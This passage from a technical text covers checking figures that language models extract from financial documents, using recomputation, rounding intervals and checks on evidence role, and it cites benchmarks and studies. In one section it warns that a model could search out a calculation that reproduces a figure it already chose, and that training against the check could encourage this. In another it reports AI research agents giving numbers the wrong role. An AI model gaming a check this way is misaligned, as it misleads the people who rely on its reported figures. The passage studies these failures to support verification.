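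Rerunning an alias lookup shows that version 12 of the client table lists "Nordhaven" as an alias of C-0417, and that the cited company number rules out C-0932. It doesn't prove that the table is right, since a bad alias such as "The Tech" gives the same wrong answer on every run. However, an auditor can find the bad entry, correct it and list every record that relied on it.

Matching code can be audited in the same way. In Tsai's thread, a search for "Eureka Aerospace" failed to find "Eureka Aerospace (United States)". ROR's product manager traced this to a rule that skips any name at least four characters longer than the search text, and proposed adding the shorter name as an alias. Correcting one mistake in a learned linker may require a new prompt or more training, which can also change other answers.

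The two methods can be combined. The model reads the context and proposes an identifier, an alias and a deciding span, and the lookup checks all three. If the model recognizes a company by a name that isn't in the table, the value stays unverified until a person confirms the link and adds the alias to a new version of the table.

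## Totals, differences and ratios from several spans

A total such as `total_fee_eur`, a profit margin, which divides one figure by another, and a growth rate, which compares two years, all need more than one cited amount. The model can declare such a calculation as a short program whose inputs are cited spans. Running the program exposes arithmetic errors, but it can't show that the list of amounts is complete. Because of rounding, a company's printed figures also may not add up to its printed total, even when all of them are correct.

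### Programs over cited spans

Suppose the Nordhaven schema also had a field for implementation's share of the fees. Without the character positions, the record could look like this:

```
{
  "field": "implementation_share",
  "value": "0.630",
  "spans": [
    {"id": "s2", "text": "12.4"},
    {"id": "s3", "text": "31.7"},
    {"id": "s4", "text": "6.2"}
  ],
  "program": [
    {"id": "total", "function": "sum", "inputs": ["s2", "s3", "s4"]},
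    {"id": "share", "function": "divide", "inputs": ["s3", "total"]}
  ],
  "round_result_to": {"value": "0.001", "fixed_by": "schema"}
}
```

The checker runs the steps in order. The sum is 50.3, and 31.7 ÷ 50.3 = 0.6302, which rounds to 0.630. The program doesn't multiply by 1,000 because the scale cancels in a ratio. The checker should still confirm that the same scale applies to all three amounts.

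*FINQA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) uses programs like this to answer 8,281 questions about reports from large US companies. Eleven finance professionals wrote the questions and the programs. The programs use ten operations. Six work on numbers: add, subtract, multiply, divide, raise to a power, and test whether one number is greater than another. The other four return the sum, average, maximum or minimum of a table row. A later step can use the result of an earlier one, as the division above uses `total`.

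About 59% of the programs have one step, and only 8% have three or more. Division accounts for 45% of the operations because financial analysis relies heavily on ratios.

Some programs also need constants. To compute $945.5 million as a share of $1.4 billion, a program multiplies 1.4 by 1,000 to convert it to millions, then divides to get 67.5%. A derivation record would have to cite the word "billion" as support for the 1,000. An average over 2012, 2013 and 2014 divides by 3, a number that may not appear in the text. The registry should therefore have an average function that counts its inputs, so the model can't choose the divisor.

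### Matching the answer or the program

Chen and colleagues scored models in two ways. Execution accuracy compares the program's result with the reference answer. Program accuracy replaces the numbers with symbols and tests whether the model's program is mathematically equivalent to the expert's, so the order of the numbers in an addition doesn't matter. They warned that execution accuracy overstates skill, because a model sometimes gets the right answer by chance, and that program accuracy understates it, because a question may have several correct programs.

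In one of their examples, a program gets the right answer by luck. The question asks for the percentage change in the total fair value of a company's unvested shares. The expert's program multiplies the number of shares by the value per share for each year and compares the totals. The model's program compares only the numbers of shares, 762 and 713. Both give −6.4%, but only because the value per share was 42 in both years.

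The two scores were fairly close. Experts who answered a sample of the questions reached 91.2% execution accuracy and 87.5% program accuracy, while the best model of 2021 reached 61.2% and 58.9%. The difference between the two scores consists of right answers from programs that didn't match the reference. Experts rarely get the right answer by chance, so most of their mismatched programs were probably valid alternatives.

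A recomputation check has no reference program, so it never rejects a derivation just for being unusual. It also passes derivations that reach the right value by chance, such as the program that ignores the value per share.

#### Errors in later systems

More recently, Khatuya, Naidu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write Python programs to answer FinQA questions and reached an execution accuracy of 75.3% (*Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning*). Of the 100 errors they reviewed, 9% came from retrieving the wrong facts and 7% from a faulty question or reference answer. The rest were logical errors.

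In one logical error, the question asked for the "variation" in lease obligations that fell from 148 to 124, and the program returned −24 where the reference answer was 24. Recomputation would accept either number if the program matched it, so the schema has to specify whether a field holds the later value minus the earlier one or the size of the change. Newer models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4, but no model can reliably guess which of these an ambiguous field description means.

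The programs in that study also copy numbers from the report, in lines such as `large_utilities_2001 = 2.4`. Running such a program checks the arithmetic but not whether 2.4 is in the report. In a derivation record, every number in a program should come from a cited span, an earlier step or a supported constant.

Models can learn to write these programs from examples. In *Gold-Guided Programmatic Distillation for Financial Reasoning over Hybrid Tables and Text*, Dong, Zhao and Chen (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on TAT-QA, a set of questions about tables and text in financial reports. A 72-billion-parameter model wrote the training programs, with the reference derivation as a hint. Dong and colleagues kept a program only if it ran and produced the reference answer and scale, which left programs for 5,190 of 6,603 questions. The small model then made five attempts at each remaining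 question and solved another 979. After training on both sets, it answered 87.0% of the test questions exactly right, compared with 78.5% for the large model with hints.

This filter checks only the result, so it also keeps programs that are right by chance, which is more likely with five attempts at a hard question than with one. Since the training data includes reference derivations, a stricter filter could also compare the numbers each program used with those in the reference derivation.

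### Which amounts belong in the sum

Suppose the model overlooks the support fee. It cites "12.4" and "31.7", declares a sum in thousands and submits 44100. The checker computes (12.4 + 31.7) × 1,000 = 44100 and accepts a total that is €6,200 too low. The check catches a missing citation only if the submitted total includes the uncited amount.

The checker therefore needs a rule for which amounts to include. For this contract, the schema could require the model to cite the whole list, from "Fees, in EUR thousands" to the full stop. The checker would find every amount there and stop if the program left one out without a reason. The rule still depends on where the list ends, so if a later clause charged travel costs separately, the schema would have to specify whether they count as fees.

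A correct total can leave out an amount. One example question in Khatuya and colleagues' study is about a company's total segment revenue "apart from miscellaneous". The answer is 2.5 + 2.7 + 2.4 + 1.7 = 9.3 billion dollars, which excludes the 0.2 billion of miscellaneous revenue. For a database field, the exclusion belongs in the schema so the checker can apply it to every document.

#### A printed total as a cross-check

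If the contract ended its list with "total 50.3", the checker could compare that figure with the sum of the cited fees. A sum of 44.1 would reveal the missing fee. The model should normally cite the printed total as evidence for the field and the individual fees as a cross-check. If the two disagree, a person should look at the document, because the author may have added the fees incorrectly or meant the total to cover something else.

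Opening and closing balances can serve the same purpose. One FinQA question asks for the net change in a company's tax positions in 2014. The table shows an opening balance of 177,947, an increase of 53,818, a decrease of 36,528 and a closing balance of 195,237. The change is 53,818 − 36,528 = 17,290, which is also the difference between the two balances. The expert's program adds another 157 for interest and penalties and gets 17,447, although the text states that the table excludes them. The 157 is also a year-end balance, down from 242 a year earlier, rather than a change. The reference answer therefore looks wrong. Comparing 17,447 with the difference between the balances would reveal the discrepancy, which recomputation would miss.

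#### Lines counted twice

When a table lists a subtotal alongside its component lines, adding up the whole column counts some amounts twice. XBRL US's *Financial Statement Tables Calculation Check of Required Context* (2021) describes an automatic test of whether the lines in a financial statement add up to the reported totals. In its example, a company reports revenue of $793,000, operating expenses of $89,995,000 and an operating loss of $89,202,000. It also lists a cost of revenue of $139,000 separately. Subtracting that too gives a loss of $89,341,000 instead of the reported figure, so the operating expenses probably already include it.

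Other figures should never be summed. XBRL International's *Requirements for Calculations 2.0* (2019) describes a bank's table where interest revenue can be added across regions but the average interest rate can't. The schema or the registry should mark rates and averages so that sum functions reject them.

#### Missing lines

When a line is absent, its value may be zero or unknown. XBRL International illustrates this with Apple's 2018 annual report, which gives cash for more dates than it gives other current assets. For the extra dates, a program that treated missing lines as zero would report cash alone as total current assets. XBRL International wanted companies to be able to mark a group of figures as complete. The XBRL US test avoids the problem by running only for the main reporting period, because companies often report only some of the figures for other periods.

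The rule can be clearer for banks in the EU because they file standard templates. Under the European Banking Authority's filing rules (EBA, 2026), a missing number counts as zero if the bank submitted the template it belongs to, and as unknown if the bank didn't. For ordinary documents, the checker could return "cannot run" when a whole line or page is missing.

Some lists aren't supposed to add up to their total. EBA and EIOPA (2024), the EU's supervisors for banks and insurers, distinguish three relations in their data format:

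| Relation | Required result | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Complete breakdown | total = sum of the parts | fees for design, implementation and support |
| Partial breakdown | total ≥ sum of the parts | "fees of 50.3, of which design 12.4" |
| Superset breakdown | total ≤ sum of the parts | customers by product, where some buy two products |

A schema can declare the relation for each total. Only the complete breakdown lets the checker calculate a total from its parts.

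The SEC required companies to link each total to all of its lines, but XBRL US (2012) noted that many filings had incomplete links. XBRL International warns that its newer calculation check can still raise false alarms when a report contains only some of the figures, and it advises regulators not to require filings to pass the check.

### Rounded figures that don't add up

Companies usually print their accounts in thousands or millions. XBRL International's *Requirements for Calculations 1.1* (2022) uses this example:

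| Item | Actual amount | Printed, in € millions |
|---|---|---|
| Debtors | €12,141,123 | 12.1 |
| Cash | €45,441,321 | 45.4 |
| Current assets | €57,582,444 | 57.6 |

The actual amounts add up exactly, and the company rounded each one correctly, but the rounded figures 12.1 and 45.4 add up to 57.5, not the printed total of 57.6. The original XBRL rule for totals effectively required printed figures to add up exactly, so these figures produced an error.

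XBRL International replaced that rule with Calculations 1.1 in 2023, and XBRL International's *Calculations 1.1* (2024) is the current version. A draft update to the EU's reporting format for listed companies requires it, according to XBRL International. The method treats each printed figure as a range of possible actual amounts. As the draft of the specification, XBRL International's *Calculations 1.1* (2022), defines it, a figure v with d decimals stands for the interval:

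**[v − 0.5·10^(−d), v + 0.5·10^(−d)]**

For 12.1, d is 1 and the interval is [12.05, 12.15]. For figures in thousands, d is −3, so 5,000 stands for [4,500, 5,500]. Intervals add end by end:

**[x₁, x₂] + [y₁, y₂] = [x₁ + y₁, x₂ + y₂]**

The parts in the example therefore allow any total from 12.05 + 45.35 = 57.40 to 12.15 + 45.45 = 57.60. The printed total of 57.6 stands for [57.55, 57.65]. These two ranges overlap between 57.55 and 57.60, so the figures are consistent. A printed total of 57.8 would fail the check because its range, [57.75, 57.85], doesn't overlap with the range the parts allow.

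Consistent here means that some set of actual amounts could have produced the printed figures. It doesn't mean that the figures are correct.

#### Where intervals apply

Intervals are useful for comparing figures that were rounded separately, such as a company's total and its parts, but not for comparing the model's sum with the checker's. Both add the same printed figures, 12.1 and 45.4, so the model's sum should be exactly 57.5. Accepting anything from 57.4 to 57.6 would let through a sum in which the model misread 12.1 as 12.2.

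If the total is printed, the model should cite it, because 57.6 is closer to the actual 57.58 than the sum, 57.5. If the total isn't printed, the database can hold 57.5 with a note that rounding could have made it up to 0.1 too high or too low.

The Nordhaven fees are exact amounts, so they need no interval. If the checker gave them one, it would accept a printed total that differed from their sum by up to €150, or by more if it also gave the total an interval.

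#### Truncated and adjusted figures

Some companies truncate figures, cutting off the extra digits instead of rounding. A truncated 12.1 stands for an amount of at least 12.1 but less than 12.2. Truncation can only lower a positive amount, so a correct total is never below the sum of its truncated parts. If the parts are 12.1 and 45.4, a printed total of 57.4 is possible with rounding but not with truncation. The schema should specify which method a collection uses, or the model should cite a note that does. Calculations 1.1 requires one method for the whole report.

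Preparers also sometimes adjust a rounded figure to make a column add up. XBRL International's 2019 requirements give the example of 10.3 + 10.3 = 20.6, which rounds to 10 + 10 = 21. A preparer might print one of the tens as 11, but a rounded 11 implies a value in [10.5, 11.5], which doesn't contain the actual 10.3. Any ratio computed from that 11 has an error that the ratio's interval doesn't cover.

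The EBA tells banks not to make such adjustments, and some companies don't make them either. For example, IBM's 2017 balance sheet shows a total of $125,356 million above lines that add up to $125,355 million.

### How long lists hide missing lines

The more lines a sum has, the further rounding alone can move it from the printed total. If n lines are each rounded to the nearest multiple of u, their sum can be off by up to n·u/2 in either direction. For 40 lines rounded to the nearest 0.1, that is 40 × 0.05 = 2.0. If the model then leaves out a line of 1.5, the recomputed sum will usually still be within 2.0 of the printed total, so the two will look consistent.

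That limit assumes the worst case, in which all 40 rounding errors are as large as possible and point the same way. Errors usually cancel. If they are independent and evenly spread, the standard deviation of their sum is:

**u × √(n/12) = 0.1 × √(40/12) ≈ 0.18**

A gap of 1.5 is about eight standard deviations, so rounding is a very unlikely explanation. The checker could fail any total outside the interval and send gaps of more than three standard deviations, here about 0.55, to a person. The estimate is unreliable if the errors aren't independent, for example if many of the lines are the same amount.

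Subtotals help more. If the table groups the 40 lines into four blocks of ten, rounding in the lines can shift each block's sum by at most ±0.5. Rounding in the printed subtotal adds another ±0.05, so a missing 1.5 would still be detectable.

More precise figures elsewhere in the document also narrow the range. When the same figure appears twice with different rounding, Calculations 1.1 uses the overlap of the two ranges. For instance, 5,000 to the nearest thousand allows [4,500, 5,500] and 5,500 to the nearest hundred allows [5,450, 5,550], so the value must lie in [5,450, 5,500].

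#### Who sets the precision

In XBRL, the company declares how accurate each figure is and so sets its own margin of error. Since April 2025, the EBA has let banks report most monetary amounts to the nearest ten thousand instead of the nearest thousand. *Adjusting accuracy in XBRL reporting files* (2025), a notice from the Dutch central bank (DNB), says that validation rules will fail less often as a result. For a sum of 40 such amounts, the margin grows from ±€20,000 to ±€200,000.

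A model that declared its own precision could widen the margin in the same way, so the checker should read the precision from the cited text. For example, "12.1" has one decimal place. Whole numbers are harder because "5,000" may be exact or rounded to the nearest thousand, and the checker has to use a table heading or the schema to determine which.

Extra digits can mislead too. The EBA prefers banks to send unrounded figures and state their accuracy separately, so a bank can report 1,534,512 as accurate only to the nearest million. The true value could then be anywhere from 1,034,512 to 2,034,512. Calculations 1.1 would instead raise an error, because the figure has more digits than its declared accuracy supports.

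### Differences and ratios

Subtraction pairs the lowest value of one figure with the highest value of the other:

**[x₁, x₂] − [y₁, y₂] = [x₁ − y₂, x₂ − y₁]**

Suppose cash rose from 45.1 to 45.4. The printed figures differ by 0.3, but the actual rise could be anything from 45.35 − 45.15 = 0.2 to 45.45 − 45.05 = 0.4, so a reported rise of 0.4 is consistent with them. The margin of ±0.1 is the same as for a sum of two figures, but here it is a third of the result.

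For positive figures, division works similarly:

**[x₁, x₂] ÷ [y₁, y₂] = [x₁ ÷ y₂, x₂ ÷ y₁]**

In the balance sheet above, debtors are 12.1 ÷ 57.6 = 21.0% of current assets. Given the rounding intervals, the ratio could be anywhere from 12.05 ÷ 57.65 = 20.90% to 12.15 ÷ 57.55 = 21.11%. The unrounded amounts give 21.08%, so the company would print 21.1%. An exact comparison with the recomputed 21.0% would wrongly reject the company's figure.

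If the denominator could be zero, the ratio has no useful limits. A profit printed as 0.0 could be anything from −0.05 to 0.05, so the checker should return "cannot run" for any ratio that divides by it.

EBA and EIOPA build longer formulas by nesting interval functions for each operation. This is safe, but the resulting range can be too wide when a figure appears twice. For a fall from 3.0 to 2.0, the percentage change is (2.0 − 3.0) ÷ 3.0. Nested functions treat the two 3.0s as separate figures, so one could be 2.95 while the other is 3.05, and the range is −37.3% to −29.5%. Rewriting the formula as 2.0 ÷ 3.0 − 1 uses each figure once and gives −36.1% to −30.5%. The registry should have a separate function for percentage changes that uses this shorter form.

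### Intervals compared with a fixed percentage

A fixed tolerance is simpler to apply than intervals. The table compares intervals to a fixed tolerance of 0.1%, which Ferguson and colleagues' benchmark uses. The last two rows are invented.

| Check | Computed from printed figures | Printed result | Intervals | 0.1% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debtors plus cash | 57.5 | 57.6 | accept | reject |
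| Rise in cash | 0.3 | 0.4 | accept | reject |
| Debtors as a share of current assets | 21.0% | 21.1% | accept | reject |
| 20 lines in whole millions, with one of 100 left out | 125,256 | 125,356 | reject | accept |
| 40 lines rounded to 0.1, with one of 1.5 left out | 198.5 | 200.0 | accept | reject |

The fixed tolerance rejects three results that rounding fully explains. It would have to be 25% to accept the rise in cash, which would make it useless for totals. The original tolerance also accepts a missing line of 100 million, because that is only 0.08% of the total, although rounding 20 lines to whole millions can't produce a gap that large.

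Intervals do worse only on the long list, where they fail to catch the missing line. Requiring a result to pass both tests would catch it but bring back the three false rejects. Checking the subtotals, or sending improbably large gaps to a person, catches the missing line without those false rejects.

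## Correct arithmetic on the wrong evidence

A derivation record can pass even if it cites the wrong evidence, as the early start date for the Nordhaven contract did. Suppose an annual report, invented for illustration, contains this table:

| EUR thousands | 2025 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Group revenue | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| Group operating profit | 720 | 600 |
| Group capital expenditure | 720 | 540 |
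| Parent company revenue | 5,000 | 4,500 |
| Parent company operating profit | 350 | 315 |

The field `group_operating_margin_2025` should hold 720 ÷ 9,000 = 8.0%. A model submits 600 ÷ 8,000 = 7.5% if it reads last year's column, or 350 ÷ 5,000 = 7.0% if it reads the parent company's rows. The checker accepts both wrong margins because the arithmetic is correct.

A model could also cite capital expenditure instead of operating profit. It would still submit 8.0%, because both figures happen to be 720 in 2025. The same mistake in the 2024 column would give 6.75% instead of 7.5%.

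All three mistakes concern a number's evidence role, meaning which quantity, entity, period and sign it represents in the source. A related problem is the chance match, where a calculation using numbers on the page reproduces a value by coincidence.

### Real numbers in the wrong role

*NumTrace* measures role errors in reports on company filings. Its value check tests whether a number's digits and arithmetic match the cited source. Its binding check tests whether the report assigns the number to the correct entity, concept, period, unit and scope.

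| Agent | Numbers that pass the value check | Numbers that pass it but fail the binding check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.0% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98.8% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 95.2% | 14.9% |

GPT-6 Astra was asked how many shares of Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022. It answered 256, which was one member firm's holding, but the whole group held 2,854,645. DeepSeek's model gave a first-quarter figure of 7,832 for Microsoft's debt instead of the year-end figure of 9,227.

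Questions about group holdings were the hardest, and fewer than half of each agent's numbers passed the binding check there. The last column of the table also includes other errors, such as wrong scales and correct arithmetic with the wrong formula. An expert review suggests that about 20% of the numbers the automatic scorer marked as binding failures were correct.

Arithmetic errors seem to be much rarer than evidence errors. In *FinVerify*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 190 wrong answers from financial agents by their earliest cause. It attributed 145 to missing, wrong or unsupported evidence, 32 to a wrong definition or method, and only two to arithmetic, signs or accounting identities. In one of the wrong answers, an agent compared Walmart's figure for fiscal 2025 with Tesla's for fiscal 2024. Nobody validated the model's labels, so the exact shares are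 rough, but rerunning the calculations would have exposed very few of these errors.

### Counting chance matches

Take a page with 69 numbers. It has 69 × 68 ÷ 2 = 2,346 pairs, and one operation on a pair can give six results: a sum, a product, two differences and two quotients. The total is:

**6 × 2,346 = 3 × 69 × 68 = 14,076 results**

Suppose a checker accepts any result within 0.5% of the submitted value, and the results spread evenly in logarithm over six powers of ten. Each power of ten, such as 10 to 100 or 100 to 1,000, then contains the same number of results. The share that falls within the tolerance is:

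**log₁₀(1.005 ÷ 0.995) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.00072**

Multiplying by 14,076 gives about ten chance matches for any figure in the range, whether the figure is right or wrong.

The even spread is a simplification. Quotients of similar numbers bunch around 1, for instance, so a figure near 1 has more chance matches and a figure in a sparse range has fewer. The count also ignores signs. If the checker compares them, negative differences no longer count and the average falls to about 8.5. The results aren't independent, since each number belongs to 68 pairs. That doesn't change the average, but it can leave some figures with many matches and others with none.

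Limiting the numbers or the functions reduces the count quickly:

| What the search may use | Possible results | Expected chance matches |
|---|---|---|
| a filing with 1,270 numbers, four operations | 4,834,890 | 3,500 |
| a page with 69 numbers, four operations | 14,076 | 10 |
| the same page, division only | 4,692 | 3.4 |
| a table with ten numbers, division only | 90 | 0.07 |
| one declared derivation | 1 | 0.0007 |

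Longer formulas have the opposite effect. The page has 52,394 sums of three numbers, which would add about 38 chance matches.

The expected count for the page also depends on precision. If the submitted value is 57.58 and the checker requires agreement to two decimals, the count falls from ten to 0.18. If the value is a rounded 8, anything from 7.5 to 8.5 matches, and the count rises to about 130. This is another reason for the schema to set a minimum precision.

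A tolerance of 0.5% is realistic. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a system that uses it to recheck calculated figures in financial answers. The system takes its formulas from a library of 47 templates, which keeps the search much smaller than one over all possible operations.

Researchers knew about chance matches before they used language models for extraction. In *A Mutual Information Maximization Approach for the Spurious Solution Problem*, Shao, Shang and colleagues (2021) studied models that learn from questions and answers without seeing the derivations. In DROP, a dataset of questions about paragraphs, an average of 5.1 candidate derivations led to each correct answer, and typically only one of them was right. In one example, a paragraph gives 1876 as the year a battle started and again as the year of an event during the battle. Either mention gives the right answer,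 but only the mention of the battle's start supports it.

### A test on 2,400 labelled answers

Tesseract Academy's *Provenance beats plausibility, but only if you scope it* (2026) reports a July 2026 study of how well simple searches detect wrong answers. The study used FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings with a reference answer and evidence page for each.

The benchmark's public release includes answers from 16 model configurations to 150 questions. People labelled 1,135 of the 2,400 answers as correct, 528 as incorrect and 737 as refusals. Tesseract Academy's program received only the question, the answer and the filing, and called no model. The results below cover the 1,617 answers that gave a figure, of which 31.2% were wrong.

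| The program flags an answer if | Answers flagged | Flagged answers that were wrong | Wrong answers caught | Accuracy of the unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the figure is not on the evidence page | 39.5% | 45.5% | 57.4% | 78.0% |
| the figure is nowhere in the filing | 4.1% | 27.3% | 3.6% | 68.6% |
| the figure is not on the page and no simple arithmetic rebuilds it | 0.6% | 22.2% | 0.4% | 68.7% |
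| the answer states arithmetic that is false | 1.4% | 90.9% | 4.0% | 69.6% |

Without any check, 68.8% of the answers were correct. Searching for the figures on the evidence page raised that to 78.0% among the answers that remained, but searching for them in the whole filing did slightly worse than no check. The median filing had 1,270 different numbers, compared with 69 on the evidence page, so a wrong figure usually appeared somewhere in the filing by coincidence.

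The page search caught between 31% and 79% of the wrong answers from each of the 16 configurations. But the benchmark supplied the right page, whereas a live checker has only the page that the model retrieved or cited, which may be the wrong one.

More than half of the answers that the page search flagged were correct. Many questions require calculated figures, and 32 of the 51 numerical reference answers appear nowhere in the evidence, at any scale. Tesseract Academy therefore tried not flagging an absent figure if simple arithmetic on the cited numbers could produce it.

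The test excused 629 of the 638 absent figures. The excused answers were wrong more often than the others, at 45.8% against 22.2%, but the second rate is only two wrong answers out of nine, so the comparison is weak evidence. The stronger finding is that the test excused almost every figure, which is expected because a figure with ten chance matches on average will rarely have none.

The arithmetic test was reliable but seldom useful. Two other tests, one for wrong scales and one for percentages given as ratios, fired too rarely to support any conclusion.

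#### Errors in the benchmark

FinanceBench gives its reference answers in two files. In 15 of the 51 cases where Tesseract Academy could compare them as numbers, the two answers differed by a factor of exactly 100; for example, one file might have 1.9% where the other has 0.019. These differences don't affect the rates in the table, which rely on human labels, but they could mislead anyone who scores answers automatically against the second file.

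The page numbers also start from zero. All 187 evidence pages that the study could locate were one page later in the PDF than their number indicates, so a program that treated the numbers as ordinary page numbers would search the wrong page.

#### Searching for a derivation and replaying one

The 629 excused figures are evidence against a checker that searches for a derivation. It tries thousands of calculations and accepts a figure if any of them produces it, whereas a recomputation check runs only the declared calculation. Under the assumptions above, a wrong value would match by chance only about once in 1,400 tries if the model chose the spans and the function without regard to the value.

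That condition may not hold. A model that starts with a figure can itself search for derivations that produce it and report the first one it finds. Training against the check could encourage this. The checker would then receive a single calculation that the model had picked from thousands. Fixing the function in the schema limits this search, and so does requiring the model to choose its spans before it computes the value.

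*VeriFin* goes further by taking the formula from the question, the calculation links in the company's XBRL filing, or documented definitions, rather than from the submitted answer. It then looks up most inputs by concept, period and unit, ignoring any figures the model extracted for them.

On 600 questions answered by Claude Haiku 4.5, *VeriFin* accepted 455 correct answers and none of the 92 wrong ones. It rejected 46 correct answers and abstained on the remaining seven. Some of the false rejections were role errors by the verifier. For example, it compared a correct figure for fiscal 2025 with facts for fiscal 2026. The method depends on XBRL tags, which most documents don't have.

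### Swapping citations between equal numbers

In the invented table, a citation can move from operating profit to capital expenditure without changing the calculation. Xu, Su and colleagues (2026) used cases like this in *Same-Number Citation Swaps* to test whether a model can judge the role of cited evidence when that role can't be inferred from the numbers.

Xu and colleagues started with ordinary errors. They had GPT-4.1-mini answer 96 FinQA questions twice each, citing a table cell or passage for every number it used. They then scored the result and the evidence separately. Of the 192 answers, 170 had the right number, but 27 of those cited evidence that didn't support it.

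These 27 were easy to catch. A fixed rule that required each number, with its sign, to appear at the cited position rejected all of them. Jev, a language model that returns a probability that the evidence supports the calculation, did about as well. With a cutoff of 0.8, Jev accepted 142 answers that were right in both number and evidence, and the fixed rule accepted 141.

One question asks for Intel's cumulative return relative to a technology index in 2010. The calculation is 157 ÷ 191 = 0.82, and the index stood at 191 in both 2010 and 2011. In one swap, Xu and colleagues moved the citation from the 2010 column to the 2011 column and left everything else unchanged. A recomputation check has to accept both versions because the numbers are the same.

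Some swaps were harmless. In one table, the number of shares a company bought back in December 2012 appears both as total purchases and as purchases under a public program. According to the text, all the purchases were part of the program, so either cell supports the answer. Including such pairs shows whether a judge distinguishes roles or objects to any unusual citation.

In the first set, Jev accepted four of six swaps to a wrong role and rejected two of six harmless swaps. For the swaps that changed only the column, Xu and colleagues then repeated the column heading beside the citation. Jev now rejected all four wrong-role swaps in that group, but its average scores for the two harmless ones fell to 0.785, just below the cutoff.

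A follow-up used 36 new pages, with labels from a reviewer outside the author team. The reviewer found 15 swaps to a wrong role, 19 harmless swaps and two pairs in which neither citation was valid. Jev accepted two of the 15 wrong citations without the repeated headings and none with them. But it rejected nearly half of the 53 valid citations either way, 25 without the headings and 24 with them.

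The samples are small, and Xu and colleagues constructed the swaps, so the results can't be used to estimate how often models make such errors in practice. They do show that a judge of evidence roles needs a test for false rejects as well as false accepts.

### Tracing results to the right experiment

Role errors also occur outside finance. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined papers written by AI research agents, using a benchmark that releases each agent's code, logs and result files. Of the 211 numerical results labelled, the files supported 158. Of the other 53, 47 appeared in the files but belonged to something else, and only six were missing.

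One paper presented a standard deviation as an average error. Another gave a baseline method's score as the new method's score. In a third, a reported multiplier of 1.57 matched only a step time of 1.57 seconds in a log.

To trace such numbers, Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a checker that uses no language model. It first finds every entry in the result files that rounds to the reported number. It then compares the words around the number in the paper with the words in the entry's name and file path. If C is the first set of words and E the second, the score is:

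**s = |C ∩ E| ÷ (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)**

The score rises with the number of shared words and falls if the entry has many unrelated ones. For example, a sentence about "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 bits matched an entry called `half_chain_entropy_bits` with the value 0.87487 and scored 0.38. A reported result of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the highest-scoring one was a configuration setting at 0.11, just under the threshold of 0.12.

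The checker also controls for chance by repeating the search with up to ten decoys, which are nearby values that the paper doesn't report. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker certifies a number only if the number's score reaches the threshold and exceeds every decoy's score. Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured false certification with one more decoy that wasn't used in the decision.

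| Rule | Results accepted | Accepted results that the files supported | Decoys accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| the value appears in any result file | 208 of 211 | 76% | 87.4% |
| the word score reaches the threshold | 103 | 92% | 18.9% |
| the value beats every decoy | 120 | 87% | 3.8% |
| both tests | 85 | 92% | 1.3% |

The first rule accepts almost everything, as does searching whole filings in FinanceBench. The word score accounts for most of the rejections of numbers that appear in the text but have the wrong role. The decoy test rejects most values that match by coincidence, but adding it doesn't improve precision on the labelled results.

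The drawback is that the checker misses many supported results. In a sample that Alfaqeeh and colleagues set aside for the final test, annotators found support for 19 of the 31 results that the checker didn't certify. The lack of certification is therefore a reason for a person to check the result, not evidence that it is false.

Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, recognized many more of the supported results than the checker did. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker accepted seven. Of the 129 results not used for tuning, 52 were accepted by both methods, and 51 of those were right.

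An operator could also test a recomputation check with decoys, by slightly changing some correct values and asking the model for a derivation record for each changed value. If many of these records passed, a pass would be weak evidence that a value was right.

### Checks on evidence role

To check a number's role, the program needs the labels that give the number its meaning. For a table cell, these are usually the row label, the column heading and the table title. The spans for the operating margin could look like this, without the character positions:

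```
"spans": [
  {"id": "s1", "text": "720",
   "row_label": "Group operating profit", "column_label": "2025"},
  {"id": "s2", "text": "9,000",
   "row_label": "Group revenue", "column_label": "2025"}
]
```

The checker should also read the labels from the cell's position in the table. Otherwise, a model that took 600 from the 2024 column could write "2025" as its label and pass. The schema then states which roles the field requires:

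```
"group_operating_margin_2025": {
  "function": "divide",
  "numerator_labels": ["Group operating profit", "Group operating income"],
  "denominator_labels": ["Group revenue", "Group net sales"],
  "entity": "group",
  "period": "2025",
  "scope": "consolidated key figures"
}
```

The period test rejects the margin of 7.5%, and the entity test rejects the parent company's 7.0%. The list of numerator labels rules out capital expenditure, even though using it gives the right value.

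Some of these checks are deterministic, but others still need a judgement:

| Check | Deterministic? |
|---|---|
| the cited labels match the labels at the cell's position | yes, once a program has parsed the table |
| the column's period matches the field | yes, if the heading gives the full period or the schema defines the financial year |
| the entity matches the field | yes for names in a saved alias table, no for pronouns |
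| the row label names the right quantity | yes for labels on the schema's list, no for new wording |
| the sign has the right meaning | yes if the schema fixes it for that label, otherwise no |
| the span lies in the permitted page, table or section | yes, once someone or some rule has set the boundaries |
| two different labels describe the same fact | no, unless the schema lists them as equivalent |

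The search scope must not depend on the submitted value. If the checker could move on to another page whenever a search failed, it would eventually search the whole filing. A schema can name the table or section to search, and the checker can stop if several tables fit the description.

Label checks also depend on the parser. *ParseBench-2* (2026) lists errors such as a column heading changed from 2023 to 2022, swapped row labels, and a dropped empty cell that shifts the remaining values left. Any of these can give a correct number the wrong label. Comparing the parsed table with the page image may catch some of them, but if a model does the comparison, the check is no longer deterministic.

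Running text is harder to check, because a number in a sentence has no row or column. In "revenue was 9,000, compared with 8,000 a year earlier", a program can confirm that "revenue" and both numbers are in the same sentence, but deciding which year each number belongs to requires reading the sentence.

Guan and colleagues let a model do that reading. For each number, the model proposes a quotation, period, unit, scale, entity and accounting basis. A program discards any quotation that isn't in the source or doesn't contain the number, and deterministic rules then compare the remaining labels. The labels may still be wrong because they come from the model's reading.

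The system's results depend heavily on the evidence available. On questions about filings with XBRL facts and calculation links, it accepted only one wrong answer in 596 decisions. On FinQA, where it had only a passage and a table, 89.0% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 83.9% if it had accepted every answer. On longer reports by financial agents, it accepted 21 of 190 wrong answers but rejected 65 of 167 correct ones.

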